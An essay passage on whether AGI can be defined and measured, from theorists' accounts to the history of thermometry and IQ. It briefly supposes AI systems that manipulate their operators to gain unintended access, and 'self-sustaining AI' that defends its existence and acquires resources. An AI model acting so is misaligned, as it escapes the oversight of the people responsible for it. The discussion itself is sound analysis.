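Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes a harder case for Deutsch. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. The model supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians checked the proof. Deutsch's argument gave little reason to expect this result, though he could reply that a proof isn't the same as an explanation, or that Price chose the problem.

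Deutsch now puts more weight on choosing problems. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a September 2025 conversation in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that language models might soon solve quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory. Altman imagined a future GPT-8 that did so and could also explain why it had picked that problem and how it had found the answer. Deutsch maintains that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software. Yet he agreed that this would be convincing evidence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He seems to be reasoning as in the arithmetic above, since it is hard to imagine a shortcut to quantum gravity.

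Wang's theory has a better record on what language models lack. In 2019 he wrote that deep learning, the method behind them, had trouble learning continuously as new information arrived. In Hendrycks and colleagues' profile six years later, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. But models adapt within a single session far better than Wang's remarks suggested. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI built by the methods he criticised, worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed.

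Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, similarly complains that a large model stays a large model even when a small decision tree would suit the problem better. He concludes that scale has widened what models cover without letting them change their own structure. This limitation matters less than he suggests if the model can write and run the decision tree as a program.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a third theory in "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022). In his theory, an intelligent system needs a learned world model, which predicts how a situation would change after each possible action. The system simulates several courses of action, compares the predicted outcomes with its goals and carries out the best one. The model predicts a simplified description of what will happen instead of every pixel, since most of the detail is unpredictable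 and doesn't matter. LeCun thought that much of the model's knowledge had to come from video and physical experience, because people rarely write down what everybody knows.

He made unusually specific claims about language models. In a 2022 interview he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn it. By 2023 OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly. He also argued that errors must build up as a model writes. If each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer irretrievably off course, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of staying on course (0.999^1,000), and a 10,000-token answer has almost none. Reasoning models now write answers of 10,000 tokens and correct many of their own mistakes, so the assumption that errors are irretrievable was wrong.

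LeCun's positive proposal has held up better than those predictions. On the Remote Labor Index, language models were weaker at 3D modelling, video and design than at writing, as one would expect if text is a poor source of knowledge about space. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), a world model that learned mostly from video, enabled robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that its training data did not cover. But this is far from general intelligence, and no such world model has yet matched the breadth of language models.

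Agüera y Arcas thinks that large-scale prediction is enough to produce generality. Predicting the next word takes more than grammar, since a model needs some geography to finish a sentence about the capital of Kenya and arithmetic to finish a worked sum. He therefore suggested to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser points out that language and reasoning can be separated in people, since some who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that the two aren't so cleanly separated in language models.

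Of the four theories, this one best fits the breadth that language models have achieved. That is partly hindsight, because he and Peter Norvig made their case in 2023, when models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Prediction also doesn't seem to be enough. Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 until developers taught them to reason at length, partly by trial and error. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better. Goertzel finds that Astra speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark. These objections don't show that the theory is wrong about where breadth comes from, but the theory gives little guidance about which tasks a model will fail.

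### Building without an agreed theory

None of these theorists could have told engineers how to build the systems of 2026, and the engineers built them anyway, which is a serious problem for the claim that theory has to come first. In 2012 Deutsch wrote that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. Even if GPT-6 Astra isn't an AGI, it is much closer to one than anything that existed then. A defender could say that each new system improves on the last without getting any closer to AGI, but if no achievement could count as progress, the claim that theory has to come first is no longer a prediction.

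Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, as a LessWrong contributor pointed out to Deutsch's defenders. Training a neural network resembles evolution in one respect, because the developer chooses what to reward but doesn't design the mechanism that earns it. Even Cleland and Chyba didn't want biologists to wait for a theory of life before making candidate living systems in a laboratory, because they thought few things could help more in finding one.

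So a theory of intelligence isn't necessary for building capable machines. It could still help people understand what they have built, for example by suggesting new tests. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues assumed that two central parts of intelligence are picking out the important features of data and predicting whatever is predictable. They used a theory of randomness to work out how an ideal system would perform, and compared language models with that ideal. Nautilus reports that some newer models did worse than older ones. But this result is only as persuasive as the assumption, and someone who thinks intelligence is mainly about adapting to new situations has no reason to prefer this test to ARC-AGI-3.

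A more practical benefit is predicting failures. In "Embers of Autoregression" (2023), Thomas McCoy and his colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. Decoding a simple cipher is such a task, since the same steps work whatever the message is. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences but only 13% of those that were improbable strings of words. In 2024 they found that o1, an early reasoning model, did much better overall but had the same weakness. Current models may have largely overcome it.

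A tester who tried only ordinary sentences would have overestimated GPT-4's ability to decode ciphers, and the scores would not have revealed the mistake. McCoy and his colleagues knew to test unusual sentences too because they had considered what the training rewarded. They didn't need a definition of AGI or a complete theory of intelligence to do this.

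## The case for dropping the term

Several critics think people could do without the term AGI. Some find it vague or misleading. Others object to the belief that AI will cross a line called AGI and that everything will change when it does. Renaming AGI would address the first objection, but people could hold the same belief under a new name.

### Effects without a turning point

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, some commentators said that AGI had arrived. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that if AGI were so momentous, its arrival ought to be obvious. They contrasted it with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and which soon changed world politics. They expect that AGI's arrival will be open to doubt and that it won't change world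 politics as quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that AI changes the economy only as people adopt it. Businesses have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and legislators may have to change the law. If a drug takes four years to design and eight to test on patients, using AI to design it in an afternoon still leaves eight years of testing. They point out that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year and mattered because it lasted for decades. An economy that grows by 2% a year is 2.7 times as large after 50 years, but nobody could identify a single year when the revolution happened.

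Adoption can be faster than this, as the fall in writing projects on Upwork suggests. A client who buys one product description at a time has nothing to reorganise. If AI caused that fall, it did so without meeting any agreed definition of AGI, which supports the claim that AI can have large effects before it reaches such a threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about danger. They distinguish a system's capability, meaning the tasks it can do correctly, from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Power depends on what people let the system do. An AI might be able to plan excellent medical experiments, but it can't do a medical researcher's job if nobody lets it experiment on patients. So they deny that people must lose control once AI reaches some level of capability. Their argument is less convincing for systems that could find security flaws or manipulate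 their operators, because such systems might gain access nobody meant to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial incentives and regulation to keep AI under human oversight.

None of this depends on the word "AGI". Even if everyone accepted Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that little would change on the day a system scored 100%. They call the many competing definitions "a symptom, not the disease". In their view, people want AGI to be a property of a machine but care about it because of its effects, which the machine alone doesn't determine.

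### Choices of value inside a definition

Even people who don't treat AGI as a threshold have to decide which abilities count towards it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that this decision is partly moral and political. It describes intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes something and evaluates it. "Health" is another example. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to call it good or desirable, so a definition of machine intelligence reflects a view about which behaviour is worth having.

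They list nine such choices. Some appear in the definitions above, such as whether to favour paid work, include physical tasks or require humanlike processes. Another is whether to compare a machine with one person or with a group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used the combined intellectual ability of all humanity as a standard, which is far harder to match than the ability of a well-educated adult.

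Defining intelligence also involves a less obvious choice about goals. Legg and Hutter, among others, measure how well a system achieves whatever goals it has, but a definition could also count the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing. A machine with that ability might object to an assignment, and a laboratory that measured only success at assigned goals would have little reason to build it.

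Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart also doubt that a shared scale can be neutral. Morris and colleagues modelled their levels of AGI on the levels of driving automation, and wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. But the best scale for one of these purposes may not be the best for another. Someone assessing the risk of engineered diseases would weight biology heavily, whereas someone measuring overall progress might barely count it.

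This is a good reason to state the choices openly, but not to stop using the word. Doctors still find "health" useful, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves say that value-laden assumptions aren't a flaw. Any replacement term would involve such choices too.

### AGI as a goal for research

In 2025 a larger group, which included all three of them as well as Salvaggio, took a stronger position. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

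- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts make claims hard to refute. For example, researchers may say that a model has "imagination" without checking whether its ability resembles the human one.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers present social and ethical choices as purely technical ones.
- Goal lottery: a goal becomes popular through money, fashion or luck rather than merit, as when researchers compete for the top score on a benchmark that says little about practical use.
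- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalized exclusion: the people a system will affect, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals. The cost of computing also keeps out most universities.

Generality debt is the trap most closely tied to AGI. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but if a developer says that a system can do anything, testers have no such conditions to work from. "General" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a system does many tasks, can learn any task, or copes with data unlike its training data, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list five other meanings.

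The link to AGI is weaker for some of the other traps. A company that stopped using the term would still want the top benchmark score and need expensive computers. The paper gives examples of bad practice but doesn't compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from the goal.

Its strongest historical example is the long neglect of deep learning while industry invested in expert systems, programs built from rules written by specialists. The example shows that experts can be wrong about which approach deserves support. But this is mainly an argument against relying on a single method, and people can pursue one goal by several methods. Researchers have worked on Wang's NARS, LeCun's world models and today's language models in the hope of reaching human-level intelligence, though these approaches have little in common.

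Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field set more goals, make them more specific, and involve a wider range of people in choosing them. They admit that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps, but they argue that people adopt AGI as a goal largely because they want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. If the field does need one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That would be a better guide to what matters, but it would give an engineer even less idea than AGI does of what to build.

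They also argue that no definition, however careful, can remove the hopes and fears people associate with AGI, which counts against the word itself. A company can define AGI modestly in a technical document and still benefit when investors imagine something much grander.

### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun and three co-authors think the word "general" is wrong. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), argues that evolution made people good at what their survival required, and that they seem general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, who is poor at chess compared with a modern program that isn't hard to write. If human intelligence isn't general, the paper concludes, a machine that matches it won't be either.

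Goldfeder and colleagues report an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who say that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these. For example, a task with 40 yes-or-no inputs has about a trillion possible cases. Almost all possible tasks of this size have no useful pattern, so the only way to master one is to memorise the right answer to every case, and an 80-year life lasts only about 2.5 billion seconds.

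People aren't universal learners, but hardly anyone who calls them general means that they can learn everything. A general hospital, for example, doesn't treat animals. Chollet also thinks human intelligence is specialised, but he calls it general in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues consider that a contradiction, though it is how people ordinarily use the word.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical argument. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. Because any system has limited resources, they also expect one that works only on proteins to predict protein shapes better than one that also folds laundry. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is good at everything people do, since real problems share patterns that most possible problems lack. Specialised systems may still do better at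 particular tasks, but Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system could catch up by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. Such a system would still be general from its user's point of view.

Their replacement is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to beat people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They haven't yet defined "useful". They would measure this intelligence by how quickly it learns. The definition is close to Chollet's but sets a higher standard. The new term drops the word "general" but keeps the breadth, so their objection is mostly to the name.

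### Terms tied to a consequence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also avoids the term. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he called AGI imprecise and burdened with hype and science fiction, and wrote about "powerful AI" instead. By this he means a system that:

- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields
- can do anything a person can do through a computer, including controlling laboratory equipment
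- can work by itself for hours, days or weeks
- can run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together

He summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He was still using the phrase in January 2026, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune on his warning about national security.

The description is more informative than "AGI" because it specifies how many copies there would be and how fast they would work. But "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is still hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the description mixes capability, such as proving theorems, with power, such as ordering materials and directing people. The description also functions as a threshold, since Amodei discusses the effects of powerful AI over the five to ten years after it arrives, though he accepts that slow experiments, scarce data and the law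 would limit what it could do.

Hendrycks and colleagues keep the term AGI but define several other kinds of AI alongside it, each by an ability with strategic consequences:

- Pandemic AI can design and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens that could cause a pandemic.
- Cyberwarfare AI can plan and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids.
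- Self-sustaining AI can operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- Recursive AI can do all of AI research and development without human input, and so create markedly more advanced systems.
- Replacement AI can do almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

Such systems could arrive before or after AGI. A system might be able to engineer a virus but not follow a film or keep a beat. A machine could also match a well-educated adult without being able to engineer a virus, since most well-educated adults can't.

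Recursive AI shows how this helps. People often ask whether AGI will set off runaway improvement in AI, but nobody can test that without first settling what AGI is. A laboratory can test whether a system is a recursive AI. It could give the system the code for an existing model, a fixed computing budget and a deadline, and record every time a person has to help. It could then compare the model the system builds with the original on tests chosen in advance. The laboratory has to decide how much better counts as "markedly" better, but it can do so before the test starts. If the system fails because a person had to choose the experiments, the laboratory also learns what the system cannot yet do alone.

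This ability may also have a real threshold. Suppose people do 5% of the work in an AI laboratory, and machines do the other 95% at 100 times human speed. The work takes 5% + 0.95% = 5.95% of the original time, so the laboratory is about 17 times as fast as before. If machines take over the last 5% at the same speed, it becomes 100 times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other limits, such as computing power and data from the real world. If a tenth of the original time went on training runs that nobody can shorten, the laboratory could never be more than 10 times as fast. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit they could be wrong about recursive improvement and want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this kind of improvement.

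### What a vague word can still do

Defenders of "AGI" reply that useful terms often start out vague. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* gives the example of "self-driving car", which people have used loosely since the 1930s. Engineers made progress on such cars without agreeing on which was the first to qualify. The term could have covered a car that followed a buried cable, or a modified 1955 Studebaker that braked for obstacles but needed its turns programmed in advance. In 1995 a car called Navlab drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States. By 2013 Google's cars had driven more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but they still had trouble in snow.

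MIRI acknowledges that these engineers also used many precise measures, including accident rates and the share of time a car could drive unassisted. That is close to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend. The engineers took their general direction from the vague term and used the specific measures to check their progress. The comparison with AGI is imperfect, because people broadly agreed on what a finished self-driving car would do. MIRI concedes that it is hard to tell how much any measured advance in AI contributes to reaching AGI.

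*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on a website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that something about human brains let people, but not chimpanzees, reach the moon, whether or not anyone can define it. Likewise, a person can burn in a forest fire without understanding the chemistry. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a vague term can't refer to something real or dangerous, but it doesn't show that the danger begins at a particular level of ability.

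The best reason to keep a word for AI with broad abilities is that using separate names can hide a common trend. GPT-5, for example, improved on GPT-4 in many abilities. Someone who tracked only pandemic AI and cyberwarfare AI might treat progress in each as a separate surprise, and would have no name for a consequence that nobody had thought to list. "General-purpose AI" could serve the same purpose as "AGI" with fewer unwanted associations, but critics of "AGI" would still need a phrase like it, and Narayanan and Kapoor already use "general-purpose AI".

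A term can describe a trend without defining a precise end point. For decades, "self-driving" was enough to describe what engineers were working towards, but someone deciding whether it is safe to fall asleep at the wheel needs to know what that car can do, and on which roads.

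## Whether measurement can come before explanation

Engineers could track the progress of self-driving cars without a theory of driving, because anyone can count accidents. General intelligence can't be counted that way because it is what psychologists call a construct, an attribute that we can't observe directly and have to infer from test results. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 7 out of 10 for reasoning, they were both reporting which problems it had solved and inferring something about how it would handle others.

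Deutsch and other critics doubt that anyone can justify such an inference without explaining what produces intelligence. If they are right, the tests and profiles are premature. But physicists measured temperature accurately before they understood heat, and psychologists have measured human intelligence for more than a century without agreeing on what causes the scores.

### Letting the procedure define the concept

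One way to avoid the inference is to deny that a score stands for anything beyond the test. This is operationalism, which the physicist Percy Bridgman set out in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, where every existing gauge failed, so he had to invent new ways to measure them. He concluded that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the procedures for measuring it.

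Four years earlier the psychologist Edwin Boring had written, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He began from the observations that people who retake a test get nearly the same score and that those who do well on one test tend to do well on another. He was also replying to public alarm over US Army tests, which had put the average adult's "mental age" at about 14. Boring answered that this was true only of intelligence as the tests test it. Skill and knowledge keep growing, and some of the army's competent surgeons had scored poorly. His definition claims too little to be open to the complaint the journalist Walter Lippmann had made in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), that the numbers make people mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule.

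Taken strictly, though, operationalism makes each way of measuring something define a separate concept. Bridgman accepted that using a metre stick and timing a beam of light give two different concepts of length. By the same reasoning, ARC-AGI-3 would measure one kind of intelligence in ARC Prize's Standard harness and another in its Provider Adapter. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply without end and scientists could never reach a simple, unified account of anything.

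Strict operationalism also makes it impossible to improve a test, because if a concept means only the procedure for measuring it, the procedure can't be wrong. ARC Prize replaced its first puzzles partly because it thought training had made the scores misleading. A strict operationalist couldn't agree, since a high score on the old puzzles would be a high level of whatever those puzzles measure, and the new version would measure a different concept.

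Neither man was as strict as this. Bridgman let scientists keep a single name for two procedures that gave the same numbers wherever both worked, and he later admitted that his slogan went too far. Boring offered his definition only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He also thought that each test measured both intelligence and some special ability, such as arithmetic, and that the special abilities cancelled out when a tester added up the scores. That reasoning assumes that a single test can be an imperfect measure of something else. By the 1950s, psychologists who still used operational definitions mostly treated them as provisional tools.

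### Temperature before thermodynamics

Temperature is the best-studied case of measurement without a theory. The philosopher Hasok Chang described it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU lecture notes of the same name reproduce much of his evidence.

People first judged temperature by touch. Then they built thermoscopes, which show changes in temperature by the expansion of a fluid but give no number. They trusted thermoscopes because the readings mostly matched what they felt, but they could also use them to correct their sense of touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives the same reading throughout the bowl.

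Thermometer makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, to put numbers on their scales. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standard. Proposals for a common one included melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a hand could bear. Even boiling water was unreliable, because its temperature depends on the air pressure, the vessel and the air dissolved in the water. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, and the water then boiled only at 112.2°C. Henry Cavendish recommended measuring the steam instead, because its temperature was much steadier. Nobody knew the full reason until about a century later, when John Aitken found that steam condenses at a dependable temperature because ordinary air contains dust.

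Fixed points still didn't settle the temperatures between them. Suppose makers mark each thermometer 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divide the distance equally. Thermometers with different liquids then disagree everywhere else, as these readings in the same surroundings show:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
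| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid expands evenly, investigators had to compare each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, which they could learn only by using a thermometer.

De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts. On his scale, which ran from 0 to 80, an equal mixture of freezing and boiling water should have read 40. According to the NYU notes, his mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury as the closest. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree, which the chemist John Dalton rejected. Pierre-Simon Laplace argued for air thermometers instead, but he relied on the false theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Starting from a theory didn't help much while the available theories were wrong.

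In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed hardly any theory. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers did much better. Two containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, so Regnault chose air for high temperatures.

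His test assumed only that a thing has one temperature at a time. It could rule out an instrument but not prove one right, because all air thermometers might have been wrong by the same amount. It could also have failed to decide between two types of thermometer, if each had been consistent but they had disagreed with each other. Chang thinks that at some point investigators had to judge whether the agreement was good enough to build on, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

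Theory followed soon afterwards, in 1854, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature without reference to any particular substance. He imagined a perfect engine that takes in heat at a hot place, turns some of it into work and gives out the rest at a cold place. The ratio of the hot temperature to the cold one is the ratio of heat taken in to heat given out. If the engine takes in 4 units and gives out 3, and the cold place is 300 degrees above absolute zero, then the hot place is 400 degrees above it.

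Nobody can build such an engine, because it would have to run without friction or any other loss. Thomson and James Joule instead forced real gases through a narrow opening and measured how much they cooled, since an ideal gas wouldn't cool at all. They used these measurements to work out how far an air thermometer departs from Thomson's scale. According to the NYU notes, the error at 300°C was about 0.4 degrees, so Regnault had come very close without a theory of heat.

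Their calculation used air-thermometer readings where the theory required absolute temperatures. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier later corrected the readings, put the corrected values back into the calculation and repeated the process. An error of 0.4 degrees is less than 0.1% of the absolute temperature at that point, so the second correction is far smaller than the first. Chang calls this pattern "epistemic iteration", in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. People could measure water's temperature before molecular theory, even if Cleland and Chyba are right that nobody could yet say what water is.

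The method worked less well at temperatures that no trusted thermometer could reach. In the 18th century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured his kilns' heat by how much clay pieces shrank, assuming shrinkage was proportional to temperature. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, one furnace came out at 21,877°F. The chemist John Daniell objected that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, so its melting point couldn't be four and a half times the temperature of red heat, as Wedgwood's figures implied. Daniell needed only ordinary experience with furnaces to see this. The methods that Wedgwood's critics preferred were no better established than his, as the NYU notes point out, but they agreed with one another.

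### Intelligence scores without an agreed cause

Human intelligence testing began in a similar way. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, recall that psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's test because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgements. Fifty years later, the test had replaced those judgements as the standard, just as the thermometer had replaced the hand. If three teachers complained that a boy with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would trust the score and look for what had distorted the teachers' judgement or held back his schoolwork.

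The scores also predict things that matter outside the test. In "Intelligence and educational achievement" (2007), Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match) between general ability at 11 and overall exam results at 16. The correlation with job performance is weaker. In "Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection" (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated it at 0.31, well below an older estimate of 0.51.

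Psychologists have something like Regnault's consistency. The general factor, or g, statistically accounts for the positive correlations among scores on different mental tests. In "Just one g" (2004), Wendy Johnson and colleagues calculated g from each of three separate sets of tests given to the same 436 adults, and reported that the three versions correlated almost perfectly. It hardly matters which tests one uses, as long as they are numerous and varied enough.

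Psychologists don't have an agreed explanation for the pattern. Charles Spearman, who discovered it in 1904, thought that a single ability, perhaps a kind of mental energy, contributed to performance on every test. Boring similarly compared intelligence to the power that drives many machines.

Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in "A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence" (2006) that the same pattern could arise with no common ability at all, if separate abilities help one another grow. A large vocabulary makes arguments easier to follow, and following arguments is a good way to learn words. In a simplified version, each ability ends up at its own starting potential plus half the final level of the other. Take four people whose potentials for vocabulary and reasoning are unrelated:

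| Vocabulary potential | Reasoning potential | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

The potentials are uncorrelated, but the final abilities have a correlation of 0.8. A psychologist who saw only the last two columns would find a strong general factor.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway offered another account in "Process Overlap Theory" (2016), in which each test uses many mental processes and different tests share some of them. If two tests each depend equally on four independent processes and share two of them, their scores will have a correlation of 0.5. They add that some shared processes, such as controlling attention, can act as bottlenecks. Someone who loses track of a puzzle will fail it however good their spatial reasoning is. In this account, g summarises the overlap and doesn't correspond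 to any single process in the brain.

More ordinary test scores won't easily decide between these theories, because all three predict positive correlations. The theories differ in what they predict an intervention would do. If there is a single common ability, increasing it should raise scores on every test at once. If abilities help one another grow, teaching vocabulary should gradually improve reasoning as well. If tests share processes, training one process should help only with the tests that use it. Such experiments are hard to do well on people, because nobody can raise one ability by a known amount while holding the others constant, whereas Joule could heat a gas repeatedly. That is probably one reason why thermometry had a theory within a few years of Regnault's work and intelligence testing still lacks an agreed one.

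### Two accounts of a valid test

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the attribute it claims to measure. This is hard to check when nobody can observe the attribute. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and, directly or indirectly, to things people can observe. To check a test's validity, the tester uses these laws to make predictions and sees whether they come true.

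They illustrated this with an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This alone is weak support, because the test might be measuring academic ambition. Further results rule out rival explanations. The scores match other students' ratings of who is tense, and are higher among patients with anxiety than among other people. They also have almost no connection with career aims or social class, though they probably would if they reflected ambition.

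The network can also change the construct. In another of their examples, a psychologist finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities all correlate, and decides that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Then a test in which people arrange blocks, with instructions given in mime, is found to correlate with them too. The psychologist has to reconsider what the tests have in common, but can keep the scores.

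In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular tests are.

A more basic objection is that a network of successful predictions may be about something that doesn't exist. *The End of Construct Validity* uses the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning materials released. It argues that, by Cronbach and Meehl's standard, chemists' measurements of phlogiston were valid until the theory collapsed and then became invalid, although the instruments hadn't changed. It seems more natural to say that the chemists never measured phlogiston, because there wasn't any.

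Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set two simple conditions for a valid test: the attribute must exist, and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both, because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, points out that for other devices we may be confident that the trait exists but not that it affects the reading, or we may not know whether the trait exists.

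IQ tests are in this uncertain position as measures of g. If Spearman was right about a common ability, they may well meet both conditions. If van der Maas or Kovacs and Conway are right, no single ability causes the scores, so the total doesn't measure one. The total would predict exam results equally well either way. A school can therefore use the test to identify pupils who will need extra help without knowing which theory is right, but someone who wants to raise intelligence needs to know.

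Borsboom and colleagues make validity depend on causes, but this doesn't prove the critics who put theory first right, because the causes only have to exist. The tester doesn't have to understand them yet. Regnault's air thermometer was valid by this standard before anyone could explain why it worked. The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Borsboom and colleagues describe what has to be true of a valid test, and Cronbach and Meehl describe how to collect evidence that a test is valid. They disagree more about what to study, since Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to trace how the attribute produces the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes. But Cronbach and Meehl had already recommended watching people take the test. This might show that many students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, in which case a low score doesn't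 mean they are bad at mathematics.

### Which conditions AGI tests meet

Measurement can therefore run ahead of theory, but temperature had several advantages that AGI tests have only in part.

Thermometry had a rough standard to start from. People could tell that boiling water was hotter than ice, so any device that ranked ice as hotter was useless. People can also rank clear cases of general intelligence. Almost everyone would agree that GPT-6 Astra is more general than Deep Blue, and a measure that ranked Deep Blue higher would need a very strong justification. But there is no such agreement about systems with uneven abilities, because ranking them depends partly on which abilities one values.

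Thermometers also became consistent once investigators had fixed the conditions. ARC-AGI-3 can meet this requirement if testers always state the harness, because Astra's score depended heavily on it, much as water's boiling point depends on air pressure. Human judges, such as the experts who compared work for GDPval, also introduce inconsistency, though averaging over many tasks can partly make up for it.

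Different methods of measurement should also agree. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test paid digital work, but AI systems have scored far higher on GDPval. The gap alone doesn't rule out agreement, since Fahrenheit and Celsius thermometers also give different numbers for the same bath, and a simple formula converts one into the other. No such formula exists for these two benchmarks, which may measure different abilities rather than one ability on two scales. Researchers can look for a common factor in AI systems' scores, as Spearman did in people's, but the history of g suggests that finding such a factor wouldn't explain it.

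AGI tests do worse when they apply a human scale to machines. Psychologists have checked digit repetition against other tests of memory, but only in people. A language model is outside that range, so a perfect score may be as meaningless as Wedgwood's reading of 21,877°F. Investigators eventually measured furnace temperatures reliably by comparing several independent methods. Testers could do the same with working memory in AI systems, for example by checking whether models that repeat long lists also keep track of long calculations.

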